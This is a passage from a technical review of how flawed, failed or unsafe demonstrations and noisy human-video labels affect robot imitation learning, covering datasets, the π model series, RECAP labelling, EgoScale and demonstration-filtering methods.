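The other option is to state the limit outright. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this for a VLA model that moves around simulated homes and handles objects. They defined costs for unsafe events, looked for situations likely to provoke them, and then trained the model by reinforcement learning to do its tasks while keeping the expected cost C below a budget b:

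maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

The program maximises J − μ(C − b), adjusting the penalty weight μ during training. While violations (C) exceed the budget (b), μ rises and safety counts for more. When they fall below it, μ falls. BC-SAC has no such budget, so a large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh a few more close passes. Zhang and colleagues reduced the cumulative cost of violations by 84% compared with the best earlier method, and task success rose slightly.

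A budget still limits only the average across runs, so a policy that is harmless in 999 runs and injures someone in the thousandth can stay within it unless injuries are weighted very heavily. Explicit limits also protect only against what somebody thought to list, and Waymo's reward, for example, left out stop signs. Even so, explicit limits address the argument about safe demonstrations, because the robot no longer has to infer where the limit is.

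### Force and near misses in robot arms

SafeVLA shows that training can make a robot safer, but it does not show that careless operators had made the robot unsafe. Researchers could test that on a robot arm by training one copy of a policy on careful demonstrations and another on rough ones, all of them successful, and comparing the forces and distances in the two policies' rollouts. In their experiments on operator skill, Mandlekar, Belkhale and their colleagues compared success rates, which would not reveal differences in force or distance. The Maniformer team came closer by measuring how hard a robot pulled on a door under two kinds of control, but it did not train separate policies on the gentle and the forceful recordings.

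Whether a policy inherits excessive force probably depends on what the file contains. Under a common form of control, an arm pushes in proportion to the gap between its commanded and actual positions:

F = k (x_commanded − x_actual)

At a stiffness k of 1,000 newtons per metre, a robot commanded to a point 3 cm inside a tabletop presses on the surface with 30 newtons. A policy trained on commanded positions can learn to aim 3 cm below the surface and press just as hard. One trained on measured positions would aim for the surface and barely press. Li and colleagues' robot struggled to press a sanitizer pump, which is a harmless example of this problem.

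Near misses are harder to study because they are rare. If 2% of demonstrations pass dangerously close to someone and the policy copies them at the same rate, a test of 20 rollouts has a 67% chance of containing none. Researchers would need 149 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and they would have to measure the distance in every rollout, including those where the robot succeeds in putting the block in the bin.

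## What large robot datasets and the models trained on them show

The experiments on operator errors used a few hundred demonstrations at most. General-purpose robot models learn from hundreds of thousands, and their developers often keep recordings of failed attempts. Some developers report that these recordings improve the robot's performance, which seems to contradict the experiments in which detours, pauses and clumsy grasps mostly hurt it.

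### How open collections treat failed attempts

*Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a collaboration among 21 institutions, pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. The laboratories had collected their data independently, so the combined dataset reflects many different standards for an acceptable demonstration and is fragmented in a way that encourages models to learn shortcuts.

Other open collections were planned more centrally. A team led from Berkeley recorded BridgeData V2 on a cheap arm, and 13 institutions recorded DROID on identical equipment. RoboMIND comes from a group that includes the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, and AgiBot World comes from the robot maker AgiBot. The least centrally planned datasets are those that hobbyists and laboratories upload with LeRobot, Hugging Face's software. SmolVLA was trained on some of them.

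| Collection | Size | Checks and failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 (2023) | 60,096 recordings in 24 environments | 9,731 recordings come from a scripted program, the rest from operators |
| DROID (2024) | 76,000 successful recordings in 564 scenes | About 16,000 more, marked unsuccessful, are in the release but not in the total |
| RoboMIND (2024) | 107,000 recordings of 479 tasks | 5,000 failed attempts come with their causes |
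| AgiBot World (2025) | Over a million recordings of 217 tasks | People verify recordings, and mistakes that the operator recovered from stay in with a note (about 1%) |
| LeRobot data used for SmolVLA (2025) | About 22,900 recordings from 481 datasets | Quality depends on the uploader, and a model rewrote unclear task descriptions |

These labels protect a robot only if the training program uses them. Plain behaviour cloning on every file in DROID would train a robot to imitate failures in about 17% of the recordings. AgiBot World's recovered mistakes are harder to handle because each contains a slip the robot should not copy, followed by a correction it needs to learn. The notes give the time of the error, so a program can separate the two, whereas a filter that checks only the final outcome would keep both.

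Haddadin and colleagues, who see value in failures with a recorded cause, leave controlled tests of the learning gains to future work.

Labels can also be wrong. In *RoboCOIN* (2025), an open collection of demonstrations by two-armed robots, human checkers found that 84.2% of the labels for whole recordings were accurate, so roughly one in six was wrong. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), which trains robots on recordings from handheld grippers, describes a review routine that takes less work than checking everything by hand. Reviewers concentrate on samples that automatic checks flag or that a model labelled with low confidence. They can mark a sample for removal or for less weight in training, and the dataset stores the reason for a rejection and the history of corrections. That history would help somebody trace a robot's fault back to its data. A fault in the data that triggers no flag, such as an arm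 that starts slightly too high every time, would probably get through.

### How builders chose their training data

Open models released in 2024 came with more detail about how their data was chosen than many of their successors do. Octo, a policy trained on about 800,000 recordings, used 25 datasets from Open X-Embodiment. Its developers dropped datasets that were too repetitive, had low-resolution images or covered very specialised tasks, and doubled the weight of those they considered more diverse. They judged whole datasets, so a careless operator's recordings in a more diverse dataset would have had their weight doubled along with the rest.

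OpenVLA's developers found that the first recorded action of every demonstration in BridgeData V2 was all zeros, a command to do nothing. No operator had caused this fault, but an early version of the model learned to output zeros and often froze. Removing the first step from each recording mostly solved the problem. The fault resembles the idle openings that stopped Cowling's robot arm from starting. It also shows that a large dataset doesn't average out an error that every recording shares.

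OpenVLA's team also tried DROID, giving it 10% of the training mixture. The model's accuracy in predicting DROID's actions stayed low, so the team removed the dataset for the last third of training. The team suspected that the model needed a larger share of DROID, or more capacity, to fit such varied data, so the low accuracy does not show that DROID's demonstrations were bad. Although DROID is varied, it is several orders of magnitude less diverse than standard image datasets by Xing and colleagues' measure.

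Re-Mix, also from 2024, replaced human judgement about weights with a calculation. It first trains a reference policy and records its loss on each dataset. It then trains a second policy while adjusting the weights w, solving

min_θ max_w Σₖ wₖ [Lₖ(θ) − Lₖ(reference)]

Lₖ is the loss on dataset k. Suppose the second policy's loss is 0.50 on one dataset, where the reference reached 0.45, and 0.30 on another, where the reference reached 0.10. The policy has more left to learn from the dataset with the larger gap (0.20 rather than 0.05), so that dataset gets more weight even though its loss is lower. Subtracting the reference loss keeps the program from favouring a dataset just because its actions are too noisy to predict.

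Policies trained with Re-Mix's weights outperformed those trained with uniform weights by 38% on average, and those trained with human-chosen weights by 32%. But the calculation measures only how well a policy predicts the recorded actions. If every operator in a dataset makes the same detour, the detour is predictable, so the formula doesn't count it as a fault.

AgiBot World's developers compared policies trained on verified and unverified recordings, and the policy trained on verified data completed more of its task. Verification can remove many kinds of faults at once, so the comparison does not show which ones affected performance.

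### Broad data first, clean data last

Physical Intelligence, the company that develops the π models, deliberately uses uneven data. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) pretrained the model on more than 10,000 hours of robot data of varying quality, covering many tasks. They then fine-tuned it on selected recordings in which operators performed one task fluently and consistently. The simplest tasks needed about five hours of these recordings, and the most complex needed 100 or more.

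The argument for the first stage is that skilled operators rarely make mistakes, so a robot trained only on their recordings gets no examples of how to recover from one. A robot trained only on the uneven data would know how to recover but would work inefficiently. A robot trained on both should imitate the skilled operators as long as it can and fall back on the broader data when something goes wrong.

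This could work because each contributor's influence depends on the situation, as in any blend of demonstrators. While a shirt lies flat on the table, the fine-tuning data contain many similar images and determine most of what the robot does. If a sleeve slips out of the gripper and folds under the shirt, the fine-tuning data may contain nothing similar, so the robot's response depends largely on pretraining. By the same reasoning, an unsafe habit or a planted trigger could survive fine-tuning if it appears only in situations missing from the fine-tuning data.

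Black and colleagues tested this two-stage training on difficult tasks such as folding laundry and packing eggs. They compared a model that was pretrained and then fine-tuned with one that was only pretrained and one trained only on the fine-tuning data. The model with both stages generally scored best, and pretraining helped most on the hardest tasks.

This supports pretraining but not the specific claim about mistakes. The pretraining data also added other tasks, objects and robots, and far more hours, any of which could explain the improvement. A direct test would be to pretrain a second copy on equally long and varied data without the slips and recoveries, then count how often each copy recovers from a dropped sleeve. Each score was also an average over only ten trials. If one version succeeded in nine of ten trials and another in five, a standard test would still give about a 14% probability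 of a difference that large arising by chance.

The weighting did not depend on quality either. Black and colleagues weighted each combination of task and robot by n^0.43, where n is the number of time steps recorded for it, to keep a few huge sets, such as laundry folding, from dominating. A set 100 times as large as another gets only about seven times the total weight, so each of its time steps counts about one-fourteenth as much. An operator's bad habits therefore do more damage per recording in a small set than in a large one. Black and colleagues say that they combined all the data they had, and that which kinds help most and how to weight them remain open problems.

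### Learning from scored attempts

The two-stage recipe never tells the model which recordings are good. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, added that information with a method called RECAP. It learns from demonstrations, from the robot's own successes and failures, and from corrections by operators who take over during an attempt. It works as follows:

1. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure.
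2. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Attempts that failed count as if a very large number of steps remained.
3. The program uses these estimates to score each stretch of a recording by whether the robot made more progress than expected.
4. It marks the better stretches with the text "Advantage: positive" and the others with "Advantage: negative".
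5. The policy learns to predict the actions in all the stretches, with that text as part of its input.
6. When the robot works, the policy always receives "Advantage: positive".

The score in step 3 is called the advantage. If V is the negative of the number of steps expected to remain, the advantage of a stretch of 50 steps, which lasts one second on these robots, is

A = V(after) − V(before) − 50

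Suppose the value function estimates that a robot needs another 1,000 steps to fold a shirt. If the estimate falls to 900 after the next second, or 50 steps, the advantage is −900 + 1,000 − 50 = 50, because the robot saved 50 steps. If the robot drops the sleeve and the estimate rises to 1,020, the advantage is −70. If the estimate falls to 950, as expected, the advantage is zero.

The team uses this fine-grained scoring when training the robot for a particular task. During pretraining, each moment's score instead depends on how the rest of the recording went, so a perfect grasp can get a negative label because the operator dropped the object a minute later. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this method is noisier but found that it worked well with large amounts of varied data.

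A small example shows how the label changes the robot's behaviour. Suppose 60% of recordings take a detour at some point and 40% go directly, and that 10% of the detours and 70% of the direct movements have positive labels. Plain cloning would take the direct route 40% of the time. A policy asked for a positive action would take it

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 82%

of the time. The developers can push further by exaggerating the difference that the label makes:

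π_new(a) ∝ π(a) × [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^β

With β = 1 this gives the same 82%, and with β = 2 it gives 97%. Amin and colleagues warn that high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so they use moderate ones.

The label supplies the outside information that the theory requires, provided that people want the task finished sooner. The method also needs accurate scores. If 15.8% of the labels in this example were flipped, the robot would take the direct route 65% of the time instead of 82%. *RoboCOIN*'s reviewers found that error rate for a different kind of label.

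On two long tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the final π∗0.6 had more than twice as many successes per hour as a version trained without the robot's own attempts, and about half the failure rate. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

The improvement was not always steady. In box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

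One experiment targeted the robot's tendency to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing down when the shirt started in a particular position. Amin and colleagues counted those folds as failures and ran two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or corrections. The robot then succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that outcome labels can remove a known fault, though the experiment used a single orange shirt in a fixed starting position.

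The researchers also compared RECAP with a soft filter, a method that gives much less weight to stretches with low scores. Trained on the same robot data, the filtering method folded T-shirts and shorts with a reasonable success rate but much more slowly than RECAP. This suggests that robots can learn something from the low-scoring stretches. The comparison is not a clean test, because the filtering method started from a pretrained model that had not learned to use the labels.

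RECAP can also miss faults that are common among the demonstrators. Its value function learns what usually happens in the data, and in pretraining the cut-off labels about 30% of the demonstration data for each task as positive. That data is better than most but may still be poor. If every operator lifts the arm too high, the value function's predictions already include the delay, and there are no recordings of the lower path to label as positive. The robot could still find that path in its own attempts, but Amin and colleagues say it explores mainly through the randomness of its policy and through human corrections.

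Those corrections always receive a positive label, whatever their score, as do all the demonstrations in the first round of fine-tuning for a task. Labeling every correction positive is reasonable if experts always correct well, but Amin and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that even experts cannot guarantee corrections of consistent quality.

The score also doesn't reflect safety unless the person who labels the attempt considers it. RECAP could label a fast but dangerous movement positive and then lead the robot to make similar movements.

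### Labels for speed, quality and mistakes

By April 2026, Physical Intelligence had extended the labels. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a general model on demonstrations, including failed ones and successful ones with many mistakes, and on attempts by the company's earlier models. Each recording can carry three labels: its length, rounded to the nearest 500 steps; its quality, on a scale from 1 to 5; and whether the robot makes a mistake in a given segment. People scored the quality and marked the mistakes.

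When the robot works, the model receives labels for quality 5, no mistakes, and a length that only the fastest 15% of recordings for the task achieved. Training sometimes leaves out one label or all of them, so the model can also act without them.

The most useful experiment for judging bad demonstrations involved folding T-shirts and shorts. Ai and colleagues ranked the operators' recordings by speed and by the quality of the fold. They trained eight models from scratch, using the top 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the recordings, each with and without the labels. Adding the poorer recordings could make the robot worse when the labels were left out, but with labels the robot kept improving even as the average quality of the data fell.

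For this task and model, labeling the poor recordings and keeping them worked better than throwing them away, which is useful to know for someone who already has a mixed collection. But going from the top 30% to the whole collection also more than tripled the amount of data, so the same number of additional good recordings might have helped more. The experiment also covers only one task, which the company had worked on for years.

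Ai and colleagues ran two further comparisons on the espresso, box and laundry tasks. The robot did worse on every task when they removed the labels, and also when they removed the earlier models' attempts. The second result is weak evidence for learning from failures, because those attempts included many successes by π∗0.6 that the new model could copy. In another comparison, removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks far more than removing a random 20%. A filter that discards unusual recordings could therefore hurt performance even if it also removes mistakes.

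π0.7 performed well despite being trained on mixed data. It folded shirts successfully in 80% of attempts on a large two-armed robot for which the company had no folding data. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%.

The model has still learned to imitate the poor recordings along with the good ones. The labels steer it towards good behaviour, but they cover only what the annotators count as quality. An annotator who looks only at the finished fold may give a 5 to a recording in which the gripper passed dangerously close to someone's hand.

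### Why small experiments give a different answer

When Physical Intelligence left out the labels, its result agreed with most of the small experiments. The Maniformer team's detours and the pauses in Cowling's recordings had no labels, so the policies could not be prompted to leave them out. The results therefore disagree mainly when the policy can tell bad data from good. That fits the robomimic result in which adding poor demonstrations helped only the policy with memory.

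The experiments also differed in whether they removed good data. In Maniformer's training sets, every recording with a detour replaced a clean one, while Ai and colleagues added poor recordings and kept all the good ones. Adding poor recordings to a dataset can help even when replacing good recordings with them hurts.

The stage at which flawed data enters training also matters. Broad pretraining did not protect π0.5 when Maniformer's detours were in the fine-tuning data. This fits the two-stage recipe, in which the last data must be clean, and the same problem could affect any large model fine-tuned on recordings from inexperienced operators.

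Finally, the failures have different sources. Many of the bad recordings that developers find useful come from the robot's own attempts, so they show situations that the robot gets into. An operator who hesitates because the video lags adds a pause that the robot does not need. According to the theory behind DAgger, the robot's own failures should help more than the operator's, especially when an operator shows how to recover. Ai and colleagues did not report the effect of each source separately.

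*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends selecting demonstrations by path efficiency, continuity and duration as well as success, while keeping movements that gather information. The same measurements could be used to label demonstrations rather than reject them. The Maniformer team could test directly whether labels solve the problem it found by training π0.7 on its recordings with detours, marked as inefficient. The answer would matter most to small laboratories, which can easily measure path length but cannot collect another 10,000 hours of data.

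Results from either kind of experiment are hard to extend to dataset sizes nobody has tried. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* that robot learning has not yet shown a reliable scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of data and performance, like those for language and images. Without one, researchers can't extrapolate a harmful effect found with 100 demonstrations to a million, and a benefit found with 10,000 hours of data may not appear with ten hours.

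### Developers who grade their own robots

Nearly all the evidence that failures help large models comes from a single company that trains the models, owns most of the data and runs the tests. Open datasets made up only 9.1% of π0's pretraining mixture, so an outsider could not repeat the training even with enough computing power. Ai and colleagues point out that even the company cannot always tell whether a supposedly new task resembles something already in its dataset, because the dataset is so large.

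Toyota Research Institute showed in 2025 that more careful testing is possible. It compared broadly pretrained policies with single-task ones in blind, randomised trials, including 1,800 rollouts on real robots. Blinding matters because the person who resets the table and judges whether the robot succeeded can favour a model without meaning to. The trials did not measure the effect of flawed demonstrations.

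In shared tests, someone other than the developer evaluates the model. *RoboColosseum* (2026) evaluates eight AI systems, five of them VLA models, on four kinds of robot at several sites. For each kind of robot, every system receives the same types of observation and produces the same types of action, which allows a fair comparison of finished systems. The comparison cannot show whether a system did better because of its failure data, since the systems differ in many other ways. To test that, a developer would have to submit two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training included the failures.

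Independent testing would still depend on human judgement. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, notes that human verdicts come closest to what people intend but are expensive, so researchers use them to train cheaper automatic judges. In π∗0.6, human verdicts on success determine both the training labels and the final reported success rate. If raters check the folded shirt but not how close the gripper came to a bystander, training can reward a dangerous movement and the test will count it as a success.

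## Errors that come with human video

Large robot datasets consist mostly of robot recordings, which include the commands that moved each arm. Video of a person has no such commands, so software has to estimate what the hands did and convert the estimate into robot actions. A policy trained on these actions can learn the software's mistakes as well as the person's.

### From a folded towel to robot actions

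Suppose a woman with a camera on her head folds a towel by pinching the two near corners, carrying them to the far edge and pressing the crease flat with her palm. *AoE* (2026), which describes a system for collecting such footage, lists three ways to learn from it. Researchers can map the movements onto a particular robot (retargeting). They can recover the hands' 3D motion and use one action format for people and robots. Or they can train a network to learn its own codes for actions without explicit labels.

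*EgoScale* combines retargeting with a shared format for wrist movements:

1. One program estimates how the camera moved through the room.
2. Another estimates the position and orientation of 21 points on each hand, relative to the camera.
3. Together these give the wrist's pose W in the room. The action is the wrist's movement since the start of the action chunk, W₀⁻¹Wₜ, which does not change when the woman turns her head.
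4. An optimiser finds joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom that match the 21 points without exceeding the joints' limits.

One number can describe how far a two-jaw gripper is open. In *DUO Policy*, Jia, Yin and colleagues (2026) calculate it from the distance between a person's thumb and index fingertip. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) considered a hand's opening too hard to estimate while the hand is handling objects, so their robot learned when to grip from robot data alone.

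When the woman pinches a corner, the cloth hides her fingertips and the software must estimate where they are. Distance from the camera is also hard to estimate, because a large hand far away looks like a small hand nearby. Moon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHND* that trackers' estimates of the same hand's size can vary by about 8 mm within one video. For an 18 cm hand half a metre from the camera, an 8 mm error in size corresponds to a 2.2 cm error in distance. If the camera points down, that error could make a gripper close above the towel or push into the table.

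A camera cannot record how hard a person presses a crease. Moon and colleagues trained a network to infer contact and force from video, using recordings from pressure gloves and pads. They recommend torque or current limits and human supervision for robots that use the network's output, because it infers forces rather than measuring them.

Even with perfect tracking, some movements would suit a hand better than a gripper, such as sliding a finger along the hem to find the corner. *AMPLIFY* (2025) notes that some methods reduce the hand to three or six degrees of freedom, although a human hand has 20 to 30. When *EgoScale* tested the effects of such simplification, policies pretrained on wrist movement alone often grasped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. Adding fingertip positions helped on some tasks, but small errors in these positions often produced implausible joint angles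 and unstable grasps.

Training on images without action labels avoids these errors. *Ego Guidance* (2026) added up to 1,500 hours of unlabelled video to a policy's training. More video improved success in unfamiliar conditions but made little difference on familiar tasks. The robot still has to learn its movements from other data, so this method loses much of what the robot could learn from the demonstrator's hand movements. *Ego4WAM* (2026) checks the action quality of each clip and keeps those that fail as video without labels.

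### Experiments that vary the pose error

To measure the effect of bad tracking, researchers need the same videos with good and bad labels. Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, used 532 cooking videos, each filmed by a head camera and four or five fixed cameras. They combined the views to get accurate hand positions, then labelled the videos again with software that used only the head camera.

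With 150 robot demonstrations per task and no human videos, policies succeeded 12.0% of the time across six tasks. Adding the videos raised the success rate to 24.7% with the single-camera labels and 41.5% with the accurate labels. The single-camera labels did about as well as the accurate ones for picking up an object (53% against 50%), but much worse for stacking (10% against 48%) and pouring (2% against 27%).

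The single-camera software placed hand joints 186 mm from their true positions on average. After the team corrected for overall position, rotation and scale, the error was only 16 mm. The software therefore got the hand's shape nearly right but placed the hand far from its true location. The policies learn to predict one second of movement, and depth errors can be larger than the distance a hand travels in that time.

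Li and colleagues also added random noise to the accurate labels, matched to the software's errors. On two tasks, success fell from 48.3% to 30.0% with noise half the size of those errors and to 20.0% with noise at full size. Because only the labels changed, this is good evidence that pose error itself lowers success. Random noise may still understate the problem if real errors are in the same direction for a whole clip.

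Even with accurate hand data, average success was only 17.5% when the network used the same layers to process human and robot actions. The team attributes this to the differences between natural human movement and robot movement, which separate layers let the network handle. In another test, the video gave no benefit when the camera images were badly mismatched (25.0% success, against 26.2% without video).

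How much an error matters also depends on when it occurs. Jia and colleagues expect an error in a label to cause harm when it is larger than the largest error from which the task can still succeed at that moment. A robot has more room for error when carrying a towel through the air than when pinching its corner. They tested this in a simulated coffee-making task by shifting an expert's actions 2 cm off course. Success fell by 9.4 percentage points when the shift came at a step requiring precision and by 0.2 points when it came in free space.

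They then added errors of up to 2 cm to training data from a different simulated robot arm, which stood in for a person. A policy trained on this data and accurate robot data succeeded 44.3% of the time without the errors, 42.3% with errors only in free space, 37.7% with errors only at precise steps, and 34.7% with errors everywhere. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact differences.

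Jia and colleagues' remedy is to train one network on hand data for the large movements and another on robot data for the precise ones. The robot learns from operators' interventions when to switch between them. With both networks, the robot made coffee in 14 of 20 real trials, compared with 2 of 20 for a single policy trained on both kinds of data. The single policy sorted more sweets than one trained on robot data alone (47 of 80 against 28), but it never finished tidying a desk, which the robot-only policy did in 9 of 20 trials. All the methods had the same total recording time, so the single policy presumably also had less robot data than the robot-only one.

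Better tracking can make old footage more useful. When Moon and colleagues relabelled existing human demonstrations with their own tracker, a robot's average success rate rose from 80.8% to 87.5%. Judging by the percentages, each task probably had only 16 or 32 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What EgoScale needed besides video

*EgoScale* gives the best evidence that large amounts of human video are useful even when the labels are noisy. It pretrained models on different amounts of video and fine-tuned each on robot demonstrations. As the video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the average task completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The study did not vary label quality, so it does not show how much the noise lowered the scores. The pretraining data also included 829 hours of accurately tracked video from *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025), recorded with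 an Apple headset that tracked every finger during filming.

The team also measured how well each model predicted hand movements in videos it had not seen, and fitted the error as

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. If the test labels came from the same tracking software, a model could also lower this error by learning the software's regular mistakes. However, the error correlated closely with the robots' performance.

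The complete recipe used much more than everyday video:

| Stage | Human data | Robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20,854 hours of video | None |
| Matched training | About 50 hours, covering 344 tasks | About 4 hours, covering the same tasks |
| Fine-tuning, main tests | None | 100 demonstrations per task (20 for rolling up a shirt) |
| Fine-tuning, one-demonstration tests | 100 matched demonstrations per object | One demonstration per object |

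In the matched stage, people wore tracking gloves and the cameras had the same viewpoints as the robot's cameras, which removed most of the errors that affect the towel video. The full method raised average success by 54% over a model without pretraining.

The closest test to folding a towel was folding a shirt, where the robot scored 88% after a single robot demonstration. That score also depended on the first two stages, which used about 1,700 robot recordings of other tasks and 100 matched human demonstrations of shirt folding. Models that skipped either stage failed. The paper reports the 88% as a success rate, but the scoring described in its appendix gives partial credit for each fold, so it may not be the share of shirts that the robot folded completely.

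### Staged video and broad pretraining

Kareer and colleagues, most of them at Physical Intelligence, needed far less video because they started with π0.5, a model that had already learned from many robots. They filmed three to five hours of people doing each task and mixed the video in equal parts with robot data from the most similar task. Adding the human video raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. The score for clearing a table of new objects rose from 53% to 63%. The robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons but not how to sort them, and human video raised sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%.

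These gains depended on broad robot pretraining, so the same footage may not help every buyer. Models with no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the usual variety, did not benefit from the human video. On the dresser task, the video did not help even at half the variety and may have done slight harm.

The footage was also tidier than what a crowdsourcing platform would collect from people doing housework, because the demonstrators repeated each task as operators do and tried to keep their hands in view. Kareer and colleagues leave video of ordinary, unstaged activity to future work.

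Human video avoids some faults of teleoperation. *HumanEgo* (2026) reports that its human demonstrations were far smoother than teleoperated ones and had almost no idle time. With total recording time fixed at 30 minutes, replacing a quarter of the teleoperation with human video raised success from 65% to 72.5%, and a policy trained on human video alone did best. Jia and colleagues found the opposite on precise tasks. The results may differ because *HumanEgo* represents actions in a form designed to be the same for hands and robots, or because its tasks tolerate larger errors. Someone choosing between the two kinds of data has to weigh the tracking errors in human video against the operator's pauses and detours in teleoperation.

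### Scoring what the robot can do

A demonstrator might flick a towel open faster than a robot arm can move, or reach somewhere the arm cannot. Jia and colleagues use software that checks during filming whether the robot could make each movement and immediately alerts the demonstrator if it could not.

Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, turn feasibility into a score. One learned model estimates the command that would produce the demonstrated movement, and a second predicts where that command would really take the robot. For each of the six components of the gripper's pose (three for position and three for rotation), the score compares the predicted value p̃ with the demonstrated value p:

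f_d = exp(−|p̃_d − p_d| / σ)

The constant σ sets how much errors lower the score. The overall score f is the average of the six component scores and equals 1 if the robot can follow the movement exactly. Training ignores moments that score below 0.7 and drops a whole demonstration if ten such moments occur in a row. The average can hide a problem, because a movement that is impossible in one component and perfect in the other five still scores 0.83.

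Fifteen people tested the system with a hand-held device shaped like the robot's gripper, so the study did not track bare hands. Without feedback, they often moved outside the robot's workspace or exceeded its speed limit. Policies trained on those demonstrations failed all 150 attempts to insert a peg. The success rate was 66% when the device vibrated to signal infeasible movements, 78% when people saw their scores on a screen afterwards, and 90% with both.

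The improvement is too large to be chance, but feedback was not the only difference between the rounds. Everyone did the round without feedback first, so they may have improved with practice. The training method for that round also did not remove infeasible movements.

### How much purchased video is usable

Yao Maoqing of the data seller Maniformer told Yicai in November 2026 that an industry story was true: a company had bought a million hours of data and could use only 10% to 20% of it. Yao blamed suppliers who record before finding out what customers need, and said there was too much single-camera footage of bare hands indoors, especially of people folding clothes. Some sellers also resell old data cheaply.

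This claim comes from a company that competes with those suppliers. Yao did not name the buyer or explain what counted as usable. The rejected hours may have contained tracking errors, but they may instead have been repetitive or unsuited to the buyer's robot. Even 10% of a million hours would be nearly five times as much video as *EgoScale* used.

### Whether video passes on unsafe habits

These experiments measured task performance, so they do not show whether robots learn dangerous habits from video. The egg-sorting result makes it plausible, because the robot picked up a rule that appeared only in film of people. The test used no separate planning step, so the video must have changed the robot's movements directly. If the woman regularly reaches over a child's hand to get to the far corner of the towel, a policy might learn to do that too.

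The tracking software has an average position error of 18.6 cm, so it could turn a reach that cleared the child's hand by 10 cm into one that hits it, or into one that passes well clear. It could also place the arm's target below the tabletop, which would make the robot press down on the table with a force that no demonstrator used. And a movement that is harmless for a soft hand that can feel contact may be dangerous for a metal gripper.

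Quality checks on video would probably miss such a habit. *SiMDex* (2026) applies stricter filtering when a policy is trained on both human video and robot demonstrations, but the filter checks only tracking quality and whether the motion is plausible. Takahashi and colleagues' score depends only on the gripper's pose, so a feasible movement through somebody's hand would get the highest score.

Researchers could test this in the same way as for careful and rough operators, using towel-folding videos in which people either reach over a dummy hand on the table or go around it.

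## Trials of methods that filter demonstrations

Someone with a mix of good and bad demonstrations but no quality labels can try to remove the worst recordings before training. Researchers have built several programs that do this automatically, using different signals such as the arm's motion, the predictability of the actions, the pace of the task, or how well a robot performs after training on the recordings.

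A small invented collection shows how much the choice of signal matters. It contains five equally common kinds of recording, and in all of them the block ends up in the bin:

- a clean recording that takes 10 seconds
- a jerky one, also 10 seconds long, by an operator with a trembling hand
- a slow, smooth detour that takes 20 seconds
- a rescue that takes 16 seconds, in which the block slips out of the gripper and the operator picks it up again
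- a smooth but dangerous recording of 8 seconds, in which the arm sweeps past a colleague's face

Suppose a filter has to remove two of the five kinds of recording. A person making that choice would probably remove the dangerous recordings first and hesitate to remove the rescues, because only the rescues show the robot how to recover from a slip.

### Smooth motion and short recordings

Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, introduced RINSE, which ranks recordings by smoothness. One of its two scores is spectral arc length (SAL). The program measures the gripper's speed over time, splits that signal into frequencies, and plots the strength of each frequency on a logarithmic scale. The score is the length of the resulting curve, with a minus sign:

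SAL = −Σₖ √[(fₖ − fₖ₋₁)² + (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)²]

Here fₖ is a frequency and Lₖ is the logarithm of its strength. A single decisive reach should give a short curve and so a score close to zero. To compute RINSE's other score, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), the program cuts the recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, fits a smooth curve to each piece, and averages the distance between the curve and the real path.

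On a simulated two-armed task, a policy trained on the 50 recordings with the best SAL scores succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy trained on all 300. On the nut-and-peg task, filtering by either score did no better than using all the recordings. The team also filtered 200 recordings of a real arm pushing a block. The robot succeeded in 88% of 25 trials when trained on 100 recordings chosen by TED, 68% when trained on all 200, and 59% on average when trained on random sets of 100. TED's advantage over the full set could be due to chance, but its advantage over random sets is probably real.

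It is less clear whether SAL measures smoothness. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested it on recordings by better and worse operators moving a can. SAL ranked a better operator's recording above a worse operator's 95.2% of the time, but ranking by length alone did so 95.7% of the time. The worse operators' SAL was more than twice as far from zero, but their recordings were also more than twice as long, and per time step the two groups' scores differed by only about 5%. Among recordings of similar length, SAL's accuracy fell to 62.8%, while average jerk, the crude measure SAL was meant to improve on, reached 89.6%. That comparison included only seven recordings by worse operators, but the same reversal appeared on the nut-and-peg task.

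The power-spectrum score in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* probably has the same weakness. It splits the gripper's position into frequencies and adds up the power at all of them, on the theory that erratic movement adds power at high frequencies. But by Parseval's theorem, a standard result about Fourier transforms, this total depends only on the positions:

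W = Σ_Ω |X(Ω)|² = T Σₜ |x(t)|² = T² × (mean squared distance from the origin)

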